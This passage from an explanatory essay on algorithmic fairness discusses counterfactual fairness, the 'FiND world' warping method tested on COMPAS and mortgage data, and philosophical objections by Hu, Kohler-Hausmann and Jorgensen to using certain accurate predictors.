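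Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, also involves an imaginary world. A model meets this standard if this applicant would have received the same score had he been native-born and therefore had a longer credit history. This test changes his group but leaves the effects of group membership in place. In the FiND world, he is still foreign-born, but that no longer affects his credit history. A model that scores everyone at 0.5 is counterfactually fair, but *What Is Fairness?* also requires scores to be accurate in the FiND world.

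The paper illustrates warping with the COMPAS data, using white defendants as the reference group and a deliberately simple causal graph. With warping, non-white defendants' predicted risk of reoffending fell by 9.2 percentage points on average. It fell for 76% of them and rose for the rest. The average for white defendants hardly changed.

Some individual changes were much larger. The model treated a 63-year-old non-white man with 23 previous offences as if he had 15, and his score fell from 0.83 to 0.30. Most of that drop came from the model giving each previous offence about a third of its former weight. The same change lowered the score of a 50-year-old white woman with 30 previous offences from 0.94 to 0.53. Warping did not change white defendants' records or outcomes, so her probability of reoffending should be the same in both worlds, and at least one of her two scores must be far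 from it.

### Resolving the trade-offs in the FiND world

Leininger and colleagues argue that the FiND world removes the conflicts between fairness measures. If the protected attribute affects neither the features nor the outcome, the groups have equal base rates, and equal base rates are one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems. A model that uses only these features will have equal selection rates, error rates and predictive values across groups, apart from chance differences.

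They tested this on 25 simulated sets of loan data, for which they could also generate the true FiND world. They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, where lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The first four rows below show gaps between groups in percentage points. The last row shows how often the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it.

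| | Simulation, real world | Simulation, FiND world | Simulation, warped | Mortgages, real world | Mortgages, warped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 17.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 19.1 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 21.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| False negative rate | 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 17.7 | 1.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Correct rankings | 88.7% | 89.7% | 89.3% | 71.6% | 71.3% |

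In another experiment, they trained models on real-world data with an increasing penalty for differences between the groups' average scores. As the penalty grew, the models performed worse on real-world test data but better on FiND and warped data. Wick and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated fair labels.

The simulation is good evidence that warping can work when the causal graph is correct. The mortgage results are weaker evidence. The label there is whether a lender approved the loan, so the model predicts lenders' behaviour rather than repayment. The 71.3% figure also measures performance on warped approvals, which never happened. The penalty experiment checks for differences between groups, so a method that removed those differences but gave individuals the wrong values might still pass.

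### Has the conflict gone away?

Base rates are equal in the FiND world by construction. Leininger and colleagues say this is justified if we presume that real-world differences in base rates come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection, but their theorem doesn't show that they do.

If the differences are real, lending as though they did not exist costs money. The five immigrants in the example have an average warped risk of 14.8%, but 33.6% of such borrowers will default in the real world. Based on these scores and its loan terms, Marta's bank would expect an average profit of 1,668 euros per loan, but it would actually lose an average of 24 euros. Society may have decided to take responsibility for the disadvantage, but the bank pays for it unless the state compensates the bank.

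The trade-off between accuracy and group fairness therefore becomes a choice between predicting outcomes in the actual world and predicting them in a hypothetical one. One can defend choosing the hypothetical world, since a norm about what immigrants should have to bear is not a prediction about their repayments. But this choice changes the claim that predictive performance is necessary for fairness. With a protected attribute, the model must be accurate about outcomes nobody will observe, and a bank can't show this with its real default records.

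The result also depends on the choice of reference group. Leininger and colleagues note that analysts could instead warp in the opposite direction and still remove the attribute's effect. In the example, all ten applicants get a loan if the bank warps immigrants to the native-born level, but only four do if it warps native-born applicants to the immigrants' level. The attribute has no effect in either world, so the bank needs another reason to choose between them.

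Using the FiND world could make matters worse at the hospital. Black patients there had an average of 1.90 chronic conditions and white patients 1.20. If injustice explains the difference, Black patients would be as healthy as white patients in a world without it. Software that warped their records to match that world would understate how ill they are now and give them less help. Obermeyer and colleagues dealt with the bias by measuring illness better in the real world. *What Is Fairness?* doesn't require the hospital to warp anything, because it allows a society to decide which attributes to protect in a given task, or to favour a disadvantaged group deliberately. But someone has to notice that removing the effects of race would hurt the patients it was meant to protect.

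There is also no direct way to check the result. The method assumes that the causal graph is correct, an assumption Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker call optimistic and untestable. If the graph leaves out something that affects both credit history and default, the warped values may be wrong for everyone.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in 2020. *Evidence Without Injustice* reports their argument that race is so bound up with where people live, which schools they attend and which jobs they can get that one can't change it and hold everything else fixed. This objection applies most clearly to counterfactual fairness. The FiND world leaves each person's race unchanged, but it still needs a causal graph that separates race from its effects. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what race is in a given society, it can't be removed as a separate effect.

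Even people who accept the causal graph may want to keep some of its paths. A genetic variant that is more common in one ethnic group may change how well a drug works, and a doctor who ignored it could harm patients. Leininger and colleagues mention a version of the FiND world that keeps paths people consider fair. But the groups' base rates can then differ again, which brings back the conflict between fairness measures.

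### Accurate predictions that should not decide

Some philosophers object to certain uses of scores even when the labels are right and the scores are accurate in the real world. *Evidence Without Injustice* compares two policing algorithms, one that sends patrols to areas with high past crime and one that sends officers where evenly spaced cameras have recorded a crime. To explain why they seem morally different, the paper proposes asking whether the evidence would still indicate crime in a similar world without the relevant injustice.

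Camera footage would still be predictive in a just society, because that depends on how cameras work. Past crime figures often wouldn't be, because crime is concentrated in some neighbourhoods partly as a result of segregation and disinvestment. Some crime would remain predictable, though, such as thefts at a busy station. The paper argues that COMPAS relies on factors, such as past arrests and employment, that would probably lose much of their predictive value in a just society. This is hard to know, and the paper requires only reasonable confidence based on causal theories and available evidence.

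The paper urges caution about using evidence that fails the test to punish or restrict someone, but argues that the failure can strengthen the case for using it to help. Suppose unstable housing predicts that a patient will do badly on a scarce drug because the patient can't store it or get to appointments. A hospital that denies the drug adds to the injustice, while one that arranges storage and transport can make the treatment work. The prediction can be equally accurate in both hospitals but justify only one of the responses.

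Jorgensen makes a more demanding argument about criminal law. A risk score reports how often other people with similar records were arrested. In her view, those people's wrongdoing doesn't weaken a defendant's claim against extra burdens, however well it predicts his behaviour. She therefore sets three conditions for using a factor as a predictor:

- People must be able to control it.
- They must be able to find out that the authorities use it.
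- Any extra burdens that people can't avoid must be outweighed by benefits to the same people.

Living in a high-crime neighbourhood fails the first condition, since many people have little chance of moving. Buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into bombs, is closer to what she would allow, because people can avoid doing it and publicising the rule would discourage preparations for an attack. She thinks the conditions exclude most uses of prediction in bail decisions and against street crime, but might permit some against white-collar crime.

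One objection is that ignoring accurate predictors will lead to more victims. Jorgensen replies that a lower average risk of crime can't justify heavy burdens on particular people who neither chose them nor receive comparable benefits. The reply is persuasive when the burden is months in jail for something a person hasn't done, but less so when the burden is small, such as a weekly phone call from a court officer, and would prevent serious violence.

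Her argument also doesn't transfer directly to loans. She derives the conditions from what a state owes the people subject to its criminal law, including a fair opportunity to avoid its coercive power. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't exercise that kind of power, and it has to estimate whether the applicant will repay. Jonas objects only that the bank used the wrong file for its forecast, whereas a defendant can object to being judged by a forecast at all.
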